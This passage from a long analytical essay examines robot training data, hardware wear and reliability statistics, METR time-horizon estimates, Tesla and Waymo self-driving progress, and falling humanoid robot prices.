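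Robots might also need more or less data than language models. Goldberg expects them to need more because he considers physical skill more complex than language. But a robot can learn about objects and instructions from web data, so it needs its own data mainly to learn movement. GEN-1 reached a 99% success rate on several simple jobs with 57 years of recordings. A six-year-old can tie a bow or find a toy at the bottom of a bag after roughly 30,000 waking hours, about 6% of the time in GEN-1's dataset. Children can feel what they touch and try things out, so better sensors and more practice may reduce the hours of data robots need.

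Recordings also vary widely in quality. Ma, Li and colleagues started with about 104,000 hours of video and kept 50,000, after removing clips in which the hands were out of view, the tracking jumped or little happened. Yuan and colleagues kept only about a tenth of their 18,000 hours. A company that announces a million hours may therefore have far fewer useful ones, and two companies' totals are comparable only if both apply similar filters.

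Repetition reduces the value further, as the Tsinghua experiment showed. Even language models gain little from training on the same text more than about four times. When Yuan and colleagues replaced a mixture of video sources with a similar amount of video from *EgoDex* alone, the error in predicting wrist position was 2.8 to 5.7 times as high. They say a difference in robot data may explain part of the gap. Ma, Li and colleagues found that adding video improved robots faster when the video also covered more tasks and places.

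### What could stop the doubling

Companies won't run out of human activity to record. If a billion people each spent an hour handling things, they would produce a billion hours of activity. The difficulty is getting permission to record it and paying for it.

The prices companies offer suggest how much they value novelty. Asimov, a San Francisco startup, pays people to wear sensors during their working day, and offers to cover their whole salary if the job is interesting enough. It also runs a cleaning service whose cleaners wear sensors. The first three-hour visit to a home is free, and later visits start at $10 an hour. The company evidently expects to learn less from a kitchen it has already recorded. As it records the easy customers and common jobs, each new kind of recording will probably cost more.

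Privacy limits the number of homes available for filming, because many people don't want strangers to keep footage of their dirty dishes and underwear. The Economist counts this among the limits on Asimov's growth. AgiBot avoids the problem by staging its own rooms, but then it has to create any variety itself. Factories are probably easier than homes, because a single employer can equip thousands of workers, but those workers may spend their whole shift repeating a few movements.

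Fleets of working robots could collect data without the wage bill, since customers would pay for the robots. But few robots are yet useful enough for customers to keep using them. The research firm Counterpoint found that more than 60% of the robots shipped in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, data collection or research. The robots used for data collection add to the supply of training data, but somebody has to pay for each hour of it, as with a person wearing a camera. Revenue from customers can fund a fleet's growth only if the robots do useful work for months without constant help.

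## From one success to years of dependable work

Months of useful work without constant help is a much higher standard than the success rates that robot makers usually publish. The Economist's report in the Hindustan Times points out that building a robot that can do a task hundreds of times a day for years is much harder than building one that can do it once, and harder still if the robot works outdoors or in a greasy kitchen. Most demonstrations don't test for this. Robots on stage tend to perform a set task in ideal conditions. According to TechTarget's *Humanoid robots not quite ready for primetime*, this shows their peak performance but not whether they can repeat it.

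### Failures per hour

At GEN-1's speed of 300 boxes an hour, a robot with a 99% success rate would fail three times an hour, so somebody would have to come over every 20 minutes. A home robot that made one bed a day at the same success rate would fail about once every three months, which most owners could tolerate.

Long jobs require more reliability than short ones. If failures arrive at a constant average rate of λ an hour, the chance of working for t hours without one is

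P = e^(−λt)

If a robot fails at a constant average rate of λ times per hour, it has a 50% chance of lasting 0.693/λ hours and a 99% chance of lasting 0.01005/λ hours, which is 69 times shorter. So a robot with a 50% chance of working for an hour without failing has a 99% chance of working for 52 seconds without failing.

This gap implies a delay but the same rate of growth. If the hour doubles every seven months, as METR's time horizon has over the long run, the 52 seconds does too, and reaches an hour after about six doublings, or three and a half years. Real failures bunch around difficult moments, such as pushing in a plug, so the factor of 69 is only a rough guide.

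A robot can shorten the delay by noticing its mistakes and fixing them. *Physical AI* gives the example of a job with 50 independent steps. If each step succeeds 98% of the time, the robot completes 36% of jobs. At 99% per step, it completes 61%. Now suppose that each step still succeeds 98% of the time, but the robot detects 90% of its failures and fixes 80% of those it detects. Its chance of getting past a step becomes

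0.98 + 0.02 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.9944

and it completes 76% of jobs. In this example, learning to recover helps more than making half as many mistakes.

GEN-1 can already do some of this. Generalist AI reports that when the robot knocks a washer out of its grip, it may put the washer down and pick it up again, wedge it partway into a slot, or use its other hand. But the calculation leaves out the time recovery takes, and some mistakes can't be undone even if the robot notices them, such as mixing the wrong chemical into a laboratory sample.

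### What an unbroken run can prove

Companies often support claims of reliability with long runs without failures. Statisticians interpret such runs using the "rule of three". If n independent trials all succeed, one can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below 3/n. This is because the chance of n successes in a row at a failure rate of p is (1 − p)^n, which drops to 5% when p is about 3/n. After 20 perfect trials, the true failure rate could still be about 14%.

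Generalist AI published several unbroken runs by GEN-1:

| Task | Successes in a row | Highest failure rate consistent with the run | Chance of such a run at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts | 86 | 3.5% | 42% |
| Packing phones | 100 | 3% | 37% |
| Folding boxes | 200 | 1.5% | 13% |
| Packing blocks | 1,800 | 0.17% | 1 in 70 million |

Packing 1,800 blocks in a row is strong evidence of reliability, because a robot with a 99% success rate would almost never do it. GEN-1 must be much more reliable than that at this task. Folding 200 boxes in a row is weaker evidence, because it takes only about 40 minutes. A robot that failed on 1.5% of boxes, or four to five an hour, would still have a 5% chance of completing such a run.

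The rule also assumes that nobody selected the run because it went well. A robot that folds boxes with 99% success will fold 200 in a row without a failure about once in every seven or eight attempts, so a company that filmed ten attempts would probably have a perfect run to publish.

If a machine works continuously for T hours without a failure, that shows only that its mean time between failures is probably longer than T/3. To show that a robot averages a month between failures, its maker would have to run one robot for three months, or three robots for a month, without a failure.

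### Figure's robots at work

Figure's humanoid robots completed the best-known long work run of 2026. heise online's *Figure AI demonstrates robot in 200-hour work deployment* reports that three of them sorted packages on a conveyor belt for 200 hours without a hardware failure. They had to find the barcode on each package and turn that side down. Brett Adcock, Figure's chief executive, had aimed for eight hours, according to Fox News. Asia Business Daily's *Three Shifts of Eight Hours, No Food or Sleep for 200 Hours* reports that the robots sorted 249,560 packages, or about one every three seconds.

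The robots took turns in eight-hour shifts, so the run amounts to 200 hours of work by one robot at a time. By the rule of three, this shows with 95% confidence that this kind of robot averages more than about 67 hours between hardware failures. That is over eight shifts, which is impressive for a humanoid, but a factory would want to know how reliable the robots are over months and years.

The learned behavior did fail during the run. techAU's *Figure's fleet of Humanoid Robots just sorted 80,000 packages in 64 hours* describes robots misjudging their grip and dropping plastic bags. These mistakes didn't stop the run, but a customer would want to know how often they happened. The test was also easier than work in a real depot, because the conveyor looped round and brought the same packages back. Figure designed and ran the test itself, but it streamed the run live, so viewers could see mistakes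 that an edited video would have left out. eWeek's *Figure AI's Robots Work 17-Hour Shift, Sort 22,000 Packages* calls the stream a rare real-time look at the robots.

Figure had already put its previous model to work at BMW's factory in Spartanburg, South Carolina. According to Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW*, the robots worked ten-hour shifts on weekdays and loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts in over 1,250 hours. In each cycle, a robot had to place three parts on a welding fixture to within five millimetres. Figure aimed for the robots to place all three correctly in more than 99% of cycles and to need no human intervention during a shift.

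The second target is much harder than the first. Loading 90,000 parts takes about 30,000 cycles, at 240 cycles per ten-hour shift, so a robot could meet the 99% target and still get two cycles wrong every shift. If a person had to step in after each bad cycle, getting through 99 shifts out of 100 without help would require no more than one bad cycle in about 24,000.

Assembly Magazine notes that Figure did not share data on how well the robots met these targets. Figure's newer model has since gone to the same factory to pick parts in the order the assembly line needs them, but Figure's *F.03 Arrives at BMW* (2026) does not report its operating hours, success rate or number of interventions.

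Companies seldom publish how often people step in when robots do paid work, although some describe the problems they had. 彭 (2026) reports in *人形机器人的寿命短板* that AgiBot's staff were confident when they sent a robot to a tablet-computer factory in December 2025, but then had to fix dozens of problems with its software, hardware and communications. Yao Maoqing, a partner at AgiBot, said customers want a robot to work as soon as it arrives, like a new car.

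### When the machine becomes the limit

A robot stops if its learned behavior fails or if the machine breaks. If these happen independently, the total failure rate is the sum of the two rates. In terms of the average time between failures,

1/M = 1/S + 1/H

where S is the average time between failures of the learned behavior, H the average time between hardware failures, and M the average time between failures of either kind. Suppose that the hardware fails every 1,000 hours, or about six weeks of nonstop work:

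| Learned behavior fails every | Robot stops every |
|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 20 minutes |
| 10 hours | 9.9 hours |
| 100 hours | 91 hours |
| 1,000 hours | 500 hours |
| 10,000 hours | 909 hours |

At first, the owner gets almost the full benefit of better software. Once the software is about as reliable as the hardware, improving it further barely helps, because the hardware limits the robot to an average of 1,000 hours between stops. A robot that drops three boxes an hour, or one every 20 minutes, needs between 11 and 12 doublings to reach 1,000 hours. By this measure, hardware won't be its main problem for years, since the doublings would take almost seven years at seven months each.

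Hand breakage becomes a problem much sooner if the owner counts lost working time, because replacing a hand takes longer than clearing up a dropped box. Suppose that replacing a hand takes eight hours and clearing up a box takes a minute. The robot then loses 0.8% of its working time if a hand breaks every 1,000 hours, and the same share if it drops a box about every two hours. Starting from one failure every 20 minutes, the software has to become only roughly six times as reliable, which takes fewer than three doublings, before broken hands waste more time than dropped boxes.

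### How joints and cables fail

Failure rates also add up across a robot's parts. If each joint in a 20-joint hand fails on average once every 20,000 hours, the hand fails about once every 1,000 hours.

Each joint has an actuator, which consists of a motor, gearing and electronics. The gearing is often a reducer, a gearbox that turns the motor's fast but weak rotation into slower, stronger movement. According to Understanding AI, two of the motors in the legs of Boston Dynamics' robot dog Spot turn 51 times for each turn of the joint.

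Motors can overheat. A motor's force is roughly proportional to the electric current through it, but the heat is proportional to the square of the current, so pushing twice as hard makes four times as much heat. A motor also heats up when it holds a heavy box still. A writer for the newsletter Understanding AI walked a Unitree robot dog home, mostly uphill, on a 30°C afternoon. The robot's internal temperature reached 84°C and its battery fell to 5% before it collapsed within sight of the front door. The writer couldn't tell whether it had overheated or run out of power. An engineer who works on legged robots told the newsletter that Unitree's cheap motors also tend to wear out sooner than those of some other brands.

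Sudden shocks damage gears. When a robot stumbles, the impact pushes its joints backwards, which spins the motor through the reducer. At a ratio of 51 to 1, the motor resists as if its inertia were 51², or about 2,600, times as great, and the gear teeth bear the load. A lower ratio reduces the shock, but the motor must then produce more torque, which generates more heat.

Many robot arms use strain-wave gears, which are compact and precise. Inside one, an oval plug turns within a thin steel cup and bends it twice per turn. With a gear ratio of 100 to 1, a joint that swings a quarter-turn and back every three seconds bends the cup about a million times in just over eight hours. Steel can survive this almost indefinitely if each bend is gentle enough, but an overload can crack the cup or make its teeth slip. The bearing around the plug wears out too. By the standard formula for ball bearings,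 life falls with the cube of the load, so doubling the load wears out the bearing eight times as fast.

Even gentle bending eventually breaks copper if repeated enough times, so a wire that runs through a moving joint will eventually fail. Reflex, a robot maker in Brooklyn, wants the wires in its humanoids to withstand at least 20 million bends. At one bend every three seconds, that is about 1.9 years of nonstop use, or eight years of 40-hour weeks. Centrum.cz's *Nový kabel pro roboty s odolností v krutu ±360°/m* reports that the cable maker igus guarantees one range of robot cables for ten million twists, and that they still transmitted data acceptably after more than 15 million. Twisting and bending strain a cable differently, but this result is fairly close to Reflex's target, which looks achievable.

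Designers can also remove the moving cable. The forearm failed more often than any other part of Figure's robots at BMW. It had to fit three joints into a small space without overheating, and its cables moved with the wrist. In the next model, Figure removed those cables and a circuit board that passed messages between the main computer and the wrist motors.

### Hands that last a month

Robot hands are less durable than robot arms because designers have to fit many small parts into little space. Brooks wrote in 2025 that nobody had made jointed fingers with enough strength, robustness and working life for real industrial use. The usual robot hand is still a gripper with two parallel fingers, a design from the mid-1960s.

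Recent figures from China support this. Dong Qinpeng, who runs development of AI-controlled robots at the warehouse-robot company Geek+, told Yicai, the business outlet that published 彭's report, that a warehouse robot makes 8,000 to 10,000 grasps a day. He said that even the leading makers' simple hands, which have few joints, last only 300,000 to 500,000 grasps, or one to two months of work. If Figure's three robots split the sorting equally, each handled about 83,000 packages, or between a sixth and just over a quarter of that lifetime. The run was therefore too short to show whether their hands would wear out.

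More complicated hands may not last even that long. Zhang Zhengtao, chairman of the hand maker Zhongke Huisi, says hands with many joints and touch sensors last between a few weeks and three months in continuous industrial work (杨, 2026, *十几万元的灵巧手寿命最多几个月 业界如何打破不耐用“魔咒”？*). They cost from over 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) to several hundred thousand, so replacing them would add a lot to the cost of running a robot. Zhang's company sells a hand with replaceable tendons, so it benefits if customers worry about durability, but Dong's estimate for simpler hands is similar.

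In many dexterous robot hands, motors pull the fingers with cords that work like human tendons. This makes the hand more humanlike and allows more joints, but the cords are hard to maintain. According to Droids, a robotics newsletter, after long use the cords cut through their guides and go slack, and bending one finger joint starts to disturb another.

Tesla has tried to solve these problems for its humanoid, Optimus. Its patents describe a way of routing the cords that reduces friction and keeps them tight when the wrist turns. But Basenor's *Tesla Optimus Gen 3 Hand Patents Revealed* reports that in April 2026 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said the patented 25-actuator hand "ultimately didn't work" and that Tesla had moved to a new version. Musk gave no reason in the reported remark, and Teslarati, a news site about Tesla, only guesses that the hand may have lacked durability, a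 stable grip or precision, so the episode is weak evidence about wear.

Laboratory tests can also be a poor guide to how long a hand lasts at work. A robot company told Yicai that some of its hands from Inspire Robots, a leading supplier, broke after lifting 5-kilogram loads about 50 times. Inspire called this an isolated case and said its hands had survived up to a million cycles in tests under load. Both accounts could be true, since a fixed test repeats the same well-aligned grip, while a robot in a warehouse may catch a box at a bad angle or bump its fingers against a shelf. The broken hands cost less than 10,000 yuan each, and the robot company thought the failures understandable at that price. Competition is making hands even cheaper, but Wang (2026) reports in *Robot hands get cheaper, but factories still want proof* that developers have yet to prove that hands with several fingers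 can do industrial work reliably and at a competitive cost.

### How wear confuses the model

Adding software failures to hardware failures gives too low a total if wear also makes the software fail more often. A model learns how a particular machine responds to its commands. According to *Physical AI*, the same command can have a different effect once the finger pads have worn down, the camera mount has shifted or a motor has warmed up. For example, a robot that has learned to hold a bottle by closing its fingers to a fixed width may let it slip after each finger pad has lost a millimetre of rubber. Because nothing has broken, a repair log would list no fault, and the failure would look like the model's mistake.

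When a robot starts failing, retraining its model on recent experience may teach it to compensate for a machine that needs repair. A model that has learned to reach two centimetres to the left because of a loose camera will miss when somebody tightens the mount. *Physical AI* recommends finding the cause before retraining. A loose mount needs tightening, while repeated failures on an unfamiliar kind of bottle cap may justify more training. If a finger stops moving, it may have hit something, overheated, reached its current limit or lost contact with the computer. To tell these causes apart, the robot has to record temperatures and currents as well as camera images.

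Wear also makes it harder to copy skills between robots. Ten thousand robots may be identical when they leave the factory, but after a year some will have fresh fingertips and others worn ones. *Physical AI* suggests trying each new model on a small part of the fleet first, including robots with warm motors, while other robots keep running the old version for comparison. It also warns against relying on the fleet's average, because a new model can improve the average while doing worse with one version of the gripper. These checks make updates slower than copying a file overnight. A model trained on the fleet's recordings also can't easily distinguish the effects of a bad movement from those of a worn finger unless each recording includes the state of the machine.

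Zhang says a model's training data has to come from the same kind of robot hand it will control, so a company that redesigns a hand to last longer may have to collect new data. The EgoScale experiment suggests this is less of an obstacle than Zhang implies, because its model adapted to a very different hand with only some additional recordings.

### Why hardware may not hold robots back

Industrial arms are good evidence that robots can be durable. Factories have used them for about sixty years, and Generalist AI acknowledges that conventional robots have repeated movements reliably for decades. Engineers usually know an arm's path and load in advance, so they can choose suitable gears and cables. A general-purpose robot will encounter loads nobody planned for, but a customer can avoid many of them by giving it a narrow range of jobs.

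Companies can also use simpler hands. Dong says two-finger grippers have essentially no lifetime problem, although they can't pick up everything in a warehouse that stocks millions of products. Geek+ chose three fingers as a compromise, partly because they leave more room for sturdy motors and well-placed cables. Physical Intelligence completed most of Holson's household challenges with simple grippers, so many chores may not need fragile hands.

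A short-lived part matters less if it is quick to replace. An engineer who took apart a Unitree robot dog guessed that changing a leg would take less than a minute. Zhongke Huisi says its customers can replace a hand's tendons in three minutes at almost no cost. If a three-minute repair every 1,000 hours were the only hardware problem, dropped boxes would waste more time than broken tendons until the software improved from one failure every two hours to one every 333 hours. Owners can also replace parts on a schedule, before they break, as airlines do. This works for parts that wear out gradually, but not for a hand that breaks on its fiftieth lift.

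Makers also don't have to wait years to find out how quickly every part wears. A test rig that closes a hand once a second reaches 500,000 grasps in less than six days. It takes longer to discover how parts fail in real jobs and then design a better version, as Figure did with its forearm after months at BMW. Inspire has likewise replaced hard plastic with metal in some of its hands, because hands on working robots need to be stiffer than those it sold for research.

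Robots' reliability can keep growing exponentially if hardware keeps improving, even slowly, but eventually it will grow only as fast as the hardware's does. Suppose the time between software failures starts at 20 minutes and doubles every seven months, while the time between hardware failures starts at 1,000 hours and doubles every two years. The software catches up after about nine and a half years, when each kind of failure happens roughly once in 27,000 hours, or three years of nonstop work. From then on, the robot's overall time between failures doubles about every two years, even if the software keeps improving faster.

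## What self-driving cars show about the rate of improvement

The seven-month doubling time in that calculation comes from programming, not robots. Self-driving cars may be a better guide, because they have operated around people for years and regulators require their operators to report some results. Most of the evidence comes from two companies. Tesla sells driver-assistance software called Full Self-Driving, which needs a person ready to take over. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis.

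### Time horizons outside programming

In July 2025 METR checked whether AI was improving as fast in other fields as in software. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* draws on nine existing benchmarks, which cover tasks such as solving contest mathematics problems, answering science questions and operating a computer through its screen. METR mostly used published scores and estimated how long the tasks would take a person. Some estimates were rough; for one set of mathematics problems, METR's Thomas Kwa timed himself.

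METR then fitted the same kind of S-shaped curve as in its software study, with an allowance for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions. If a benchmark had separate scores for easy and hard tasks, METR fitted both the time horizon and the curve's steepness to them. If it had only an overall score, METR used the steepness from its software tests, where doubling a task's length raises the odds of failure by about 80%, and calculated the horizon that would produce that score. This shortcut can give large errors when the horizon is far from the length of a typical task in the benchmark.

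In software, science questions and mathematics contests, the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, doubling every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew about as fast. Tesla's self-driving software improved much more slowly, with its horizon doubling about every 20 months. METR found no field where progress was clearly slower than exponential.

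Time horizons don't suit fields where longer tasks aren't much harder. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, correctly answered 82% of questions about videos under two minutes long and 67% of questions about videos 30 to 60 minutes long. METR left a benchmark out of its main analysis if, for most models, doubling a task's length raised the odds of failure by less than 28%. Repetitive robot jobs, such as folding shirts all day, might also fall below that threshold.

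The study also covers RLBench, a set of tasks for a simulated robot arm. METR used 18 of them and assumed that each would take a person as long as the recorded demonstration. METR charted the result but gave no doubling time, so RLBench supports only the general finding that progress was not clearly slower than exponential. Even that support is weak, because METR still wanted task-by-task scores to test whether longer tasks are harder for the models.

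### How METR measured Tesla's progress

The Tesla estimate starts from the website Tesla FSD Tracker, which combines driver surveys with data from two tracking apps. The site records how far cars travel between disengagements, when the driver takes over from the software. METR dropped software versions with few recorded miles and gave city and highway miles equal weight. It then converted distance into time by assuming speeds of 30 miles an hour in cities and 60 on highways.

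Suppose a version averages 400 miles between disengagements. The 200 city miles take 6 hours 40 minutes and the 200 highway miles take 3 hours 20 minutes, or 10 hours in all. If disengagements arrive at a constant average rate, the car has an even chance of lasting

10 × ln 2 = 6.9 hours

and METR counts that as its time horizon. The assumed speeds and the factor of ln 2 change the horizon but not the doubling time, because they multiply every version's result by the same amount.

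However, changes in how people use the software could distort the doubling time. METR notes that drivers may switch it on only in conditions they know it can handle. The data will understate the software's progress if drivers try it on harder roads as it gets better, and overstate it if they come to trust the software and wait longer before taking over. Drivers also take over for reasons unrelated to safety, such as wanting a different lane.

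The estimate also depends on the method used. *Cross-domain time horizon*, a preliminary version of the study, estimated that Tesla's software had improved sixfold in three years, which implies a doubling time of 14 months rather than 20.

If the time between disengagements doubles every 20 months, it grows by a factor of 64 in ten years, compared with about 145,000 if it doubles every seven months. A car that starts at one disengagement every 10 hours would reach one every 27 days of nonstop driving at the slower rate and one every 165 years at the faster rate.

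The physical world may not explain the whole difference. Driving was the only field that METR measured in real use. The other results came from benchmarks, which are usually easy to run and score, and therefore easier for developers to improve on. METR doesn't know whether AI improves faster on benchmarks than on real work. The Tesla figure also measures mean time between failures, whereas the others measure how hard a task AI can do. A mathematics model that solved harder problems every few months might still take years to stop making occasional mistakes on easy ones.

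A reader of the preliminary version objected to studying Tesla because the leader's progress matters more. METR agrees that Waymo is probably far ahead, but Waymo doesn't publish the disengagement data that the method needs. The post's author had seen claims of one disengagement every 17,000 miles but did not believe them without a precise definition. Waymo does publish other figures, which give a partial answer.

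### Waymo's growth

Waymo's cars completed their first million miles without a driver in January 2023, according to Waymo's *First Million Rider-Only Miles* (2023). The total reached 22 million by June 2024, more than quadrupled to 96 million by June 2025, and almost tripled to 271 million by June 2026. The latest total covers only five cities, so it leaves out Waymo's newest markets.

A running total can hide a slowdown, because it rises even if the cars drive no more than they did the year before. Weekly rides are more revealing:

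| Date | Rides a week | Doubling time since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 10,000 | |
| August 2024 | 100,000 | 4.5 months |
| April 2025 | 250,000 | 6 months |
| February 2026 | 400,000 | 15 months |

On a logarithmic chart, these points bend downward instead of forming a straight line. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* extrapolated from the growth between 2023 and 2025 to a million rides a week by early 2026, but Waymo reached about 400,000.

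Monthly data from California's regulator show the same slowdown. Rides in September 2025 were up about 182% from a year earlier, as the blogger Donnelly reported, but rides in September 2026 were up only 50%. The doubling time therefore lengthened from eight months to about 20. An average over the whole period hides this change. Abdelhalim's *Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles* analyzed about 14 million trips in California and, according to Streetsblog California (2026), found average growth of 15% a month since August 2023, which would double the service every five months.

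The driving software may have kept improving during the slowdown, because growth also depends on how many cars Waymo has and where it may operate. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) shows that the dip in rides in the summer of 2026 coincided with a pause in freeway service, and that rides reached a record in September. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) cites a report that the company wants to expand its fleet of about 4,000 cars fivefold in 14 months. If it succeeds, the fleet will double every six months, even if each car drives no better than before.

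So far investors have paid for much of this expansion. Infobae's *Alphabet apuesta por los robotaxis de Waymo* (2026) reports that Waymo raised $16 billion in February 2026 and later borrowed $5 billion. Revenue at the Alphabet division that includes Waymo rose 8% in the year to the third quarter, while its quarterly operating loss grew from $1.43 billion to $2.05 billion. The division includes other businesses, so these figures don't show Waymo's own profit or loss. Forecasts of self-accelerating robot production would eventually require robots to earn enough to pay for their own growth, and the figures give little sign that Waymo's fleet does so yet.

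### More data and compute for driving

Waymo has also tested whether driving models follow scaling laws. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) used almost half a million hours of driving by the company's human safety drivers. GEN-1 learned from about as many hours of people handling objects, but those hours had to cover far more kinds of movement.

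The team trained 84 models, the largest with 118 million parameters. Each model took five seconds of traffic as input and predicted how up to eight road users would move over the next 11 seconds. It represented their movements as a series of tokens, much as a language model represents a sentence. Prediction error fell as computing power grew, and the best fit was a power law with a floor. The curve was flattening toward that floor within the range tested. The team suspects several causes, including too little data, overlapping examples and a simplified description of each scene. Traffic could also be partly unpredictable, in which case no model can do much better.

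Lower prediction error also went with better driving in simulation. The team had the models drive a simulated car for 30 seconds at a time among other vehicles, some of which could react to it. A model failed if it caused a collision or if its progress along the route differed greatly from the human driver's. Larger training budgets led to fewer failures, again with signs of a floor. This is better evidence than prediction error alone, because a model's mistakes affected the situations it then had to handle. Baniodeh and colleagues caution that their budgets don't cover a wide enough range to establish a power law for these failures.

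*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a similar curve for models that imitate recorded drivers. In simulated tests, their performance had nearly leveled off after about 20,000 training scenes. A plateau in one experiment may only reflect that experiment's design, but both results are reasons not to extend a straight line on a logarithmic chart very far.

One likely difficulty is that most driving is uneventful, and ordinary situations such as going straight dominate the data used by Baniodeh and colleagues. With the same training compute, the best driving model was about 50 times smaller than the best language model and needed correspondingly more data. The team thinks this may be because it takes a great deal of driving data to include enough unusual situations. Another million miles of straight road would add little, like the repeated recordings in the Tsinghua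 experiment.

### Fewer injuries and a freeway ban

By June 2026, Waymo's cars had been in 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same 271 million miles, according to the company's online safety data. Its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with an estimated 3.77 for human drivers. Waymo counts every crash its cars were in, regardless of fault. It adjusts the human figure for unreported crashes and for the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

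The company did this analysis itself, but independent research also favors its cars. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports on an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study of about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Waymo had 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report to police than human drivers did, although its rate in Austin was higher than theirs.

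How fast the cars are getting safer is less clear. After 22 million miles, Waymo had 73% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, according to Highways News' *Waymo publishes data suggesting its robotaxis are almost four times safer*. The reduction has since grown to 82%, so Waymo's injury crash rate fell from 27% of the human rate to 18%, or by a third in two years. At that pace, the average distance between injury crashes would take almost three and a half years to double. The 82% figure hardly changed between the end of 2025 and June 2026, while Waymo added about 100 million miles.

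But this probably understates how much the software improved. Of the roughly 180 injury crashes in Waymo's data, 88 were front-to-rear collisions, in which one vehicle runs into the back of another, and better driving can't prevent all of these. Injuries in crashes at intersections, where the software has more influence, were already 96% rarer than for human drivers. The earlier figure also came from only two cities.

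The rate of improvement also depends on what is measured. From the second to the third quarter of 2026, Waymo's rate of collisions in California, including minor contact, fell from about 10 per million miles to 6. Over the same period, Hubbard found that the cars stopped for help from Waymo's remote staff at an unchanged rate of 4.9 times per 1,000 miles. Two quarters are too few to establish a trend, and a car that stops more often isn't necessarily a worse driver, because asking for help may be the right decision.

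Waymo could not keep operating on freeways without interruption, despite its good average safety. It began carrying passengers on California freeways in November 2025 and stopped in May 2026 after its cars drove into construction zones. It recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles in June and returned to the freeways at the end of July. The recall report described more than a dozen such incursions, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026). On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars entered another closed work zone, near Burlingame. The next day, one tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic in San Francisco.

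California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless taxis from the state's freeways on November 11, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". The ban will last until Waymo shows that its cars respond correctly to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Waymo said the construction-zone incidents caused no collisions or injuries, but it suspended freeway rides in its other markets too (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*).

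Waymo's safety comparison is consistent with the freeway ban because its human benchmark excludes freeways. Waymo's cars have also had trouble with other unusual situations. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles in December 2025 after some passed stopped school buses with flashing lights. In May 2026, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because cars were entering flooded streets. SlashGear's *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up* reports two more recalls within days of the ban.

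These episodes show a drawback of copying skills between robots. Three cars with the same software can all misread the same road closure, which three human drivers probably wouldn't do. A mistake that is rare for each car may become a problem for the whole fleet, and the regulator may restrict every car at once. More recordings alone may not solve this problem. The dataset that Baniodeh and colleagues used already included freeways, construction zones and emergency vehicles, although the models in that study are not the software that drives Waymo's taxis.

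### From cars to other robots

Cars had several advantages that household and factory robots lack. One is that their hardware was mature before anybody automated the driving. Waymo can buy vehicles from an established manufacturer and add sensors and computers, whereas makers of humanoid robots still struggle to build hands that last more than a few months.

Good training data was also easier to collect for self-driving cars. A safety driver uses the same car, wheel and pedals as the software, so the recordings match what the machine can do. Waymo's cars also record other vehicles. When Baniodeh and colleagues trained models only on the movements of other road users, ten observed miles helped as much as two or three miles of demonstrations. That is encouraging for robots that learn from video of people, although a gripper moves much less like a human hand than one car moves like another.

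A self-driving car also has to avoid touching anything except the road, and it controls little beyond steering and speed. A robot packing a suitcase has to grip each item, and a small error in force may crush or drop it. This suggests that manipulation will take longer to master than driving, even if developers can collect as much data for it.

Safety requirements delay self-driving cars more than they would delay some robots. A driving error can kill, so a company can't put driverless cars on the road at 99% reliability and let them learn from their mistakes. METR notes that Waymo has claimed thousands of miles between interventions since 2017, although it is unclear what counted as an intervention. If the claim was roughly right, Waymo still needed about five more years to drive its first million miles without anyone at the wheel. A robot folding boxes behind a fence could start paid work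 much earlier, because its mistakes would only damage cardboard. A heavy humanoid in a home with small children would have to meet a safety standard closer to the one for cars.

Waymo's taxis also show that a robot can do paid work without being fully independent. They stop and need remote help 4.9 times per 1,000 miles, which is about once every 204 miles, or every seven hours at 30 miles an hour. GEN-1, which folds boxes with a 99% success rate, fails every 20 minutes. Its time between failures would have to double between four and five times to reach seven hours, which would take about two and a half years at METR's long-run rate for software and just over seven years at METR's rate for Tesla. A remote helper would also have to be able to fix the robot's mistakes, which is easier when a car has stopped at a confusing junction than when a robot has spilled a bag of rice.

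## The price of robots and the speed of manufacture

Humanoid robots have become much cheaper, but how quickly depends on which robots one compares. According to the Hindustan Times article, the average price of a humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree fell 72% in two years, from 593,400 yuan (about $82,600) in 2023 to 166,400 yuan (about $23,000) in 2025. At that rate, the price halves every 13 months. The same article's comparison of two research robots implies a slower decline. One of Righetti's first humanoids cost around $1 million in the mid-2000s, and an equivalent machine from a large Chinese manufacturer now costs about $50,000. Over those roughly 20 years, the price halved every 4.6 years on average.

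### What Unitree's average leaves out

The 13-month figure starts from just five robots. Unitree sold five humanoids in 2023, all of them its full-size H1, at a time when few companies had any to sell. In its prospectus, Unitree warns that their price isn't comparable with later years. The prospectus also gives gross margins, the share of the price left after production costs. Together with the sales figures in Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics IPO Reaches Key Milestone* and China Daily's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026), these show roughly what each robot cost to make:

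| Year | Humanoids sold | Average price (yuan) | Gross margin | Production cost per robot (yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 593,400 | 88% | 73,000 |
| 2024 | 410 | 260,700 | 69% | 80,000 |
| 2025 | 5,217 | 166,400 | 63% | 61,000 |

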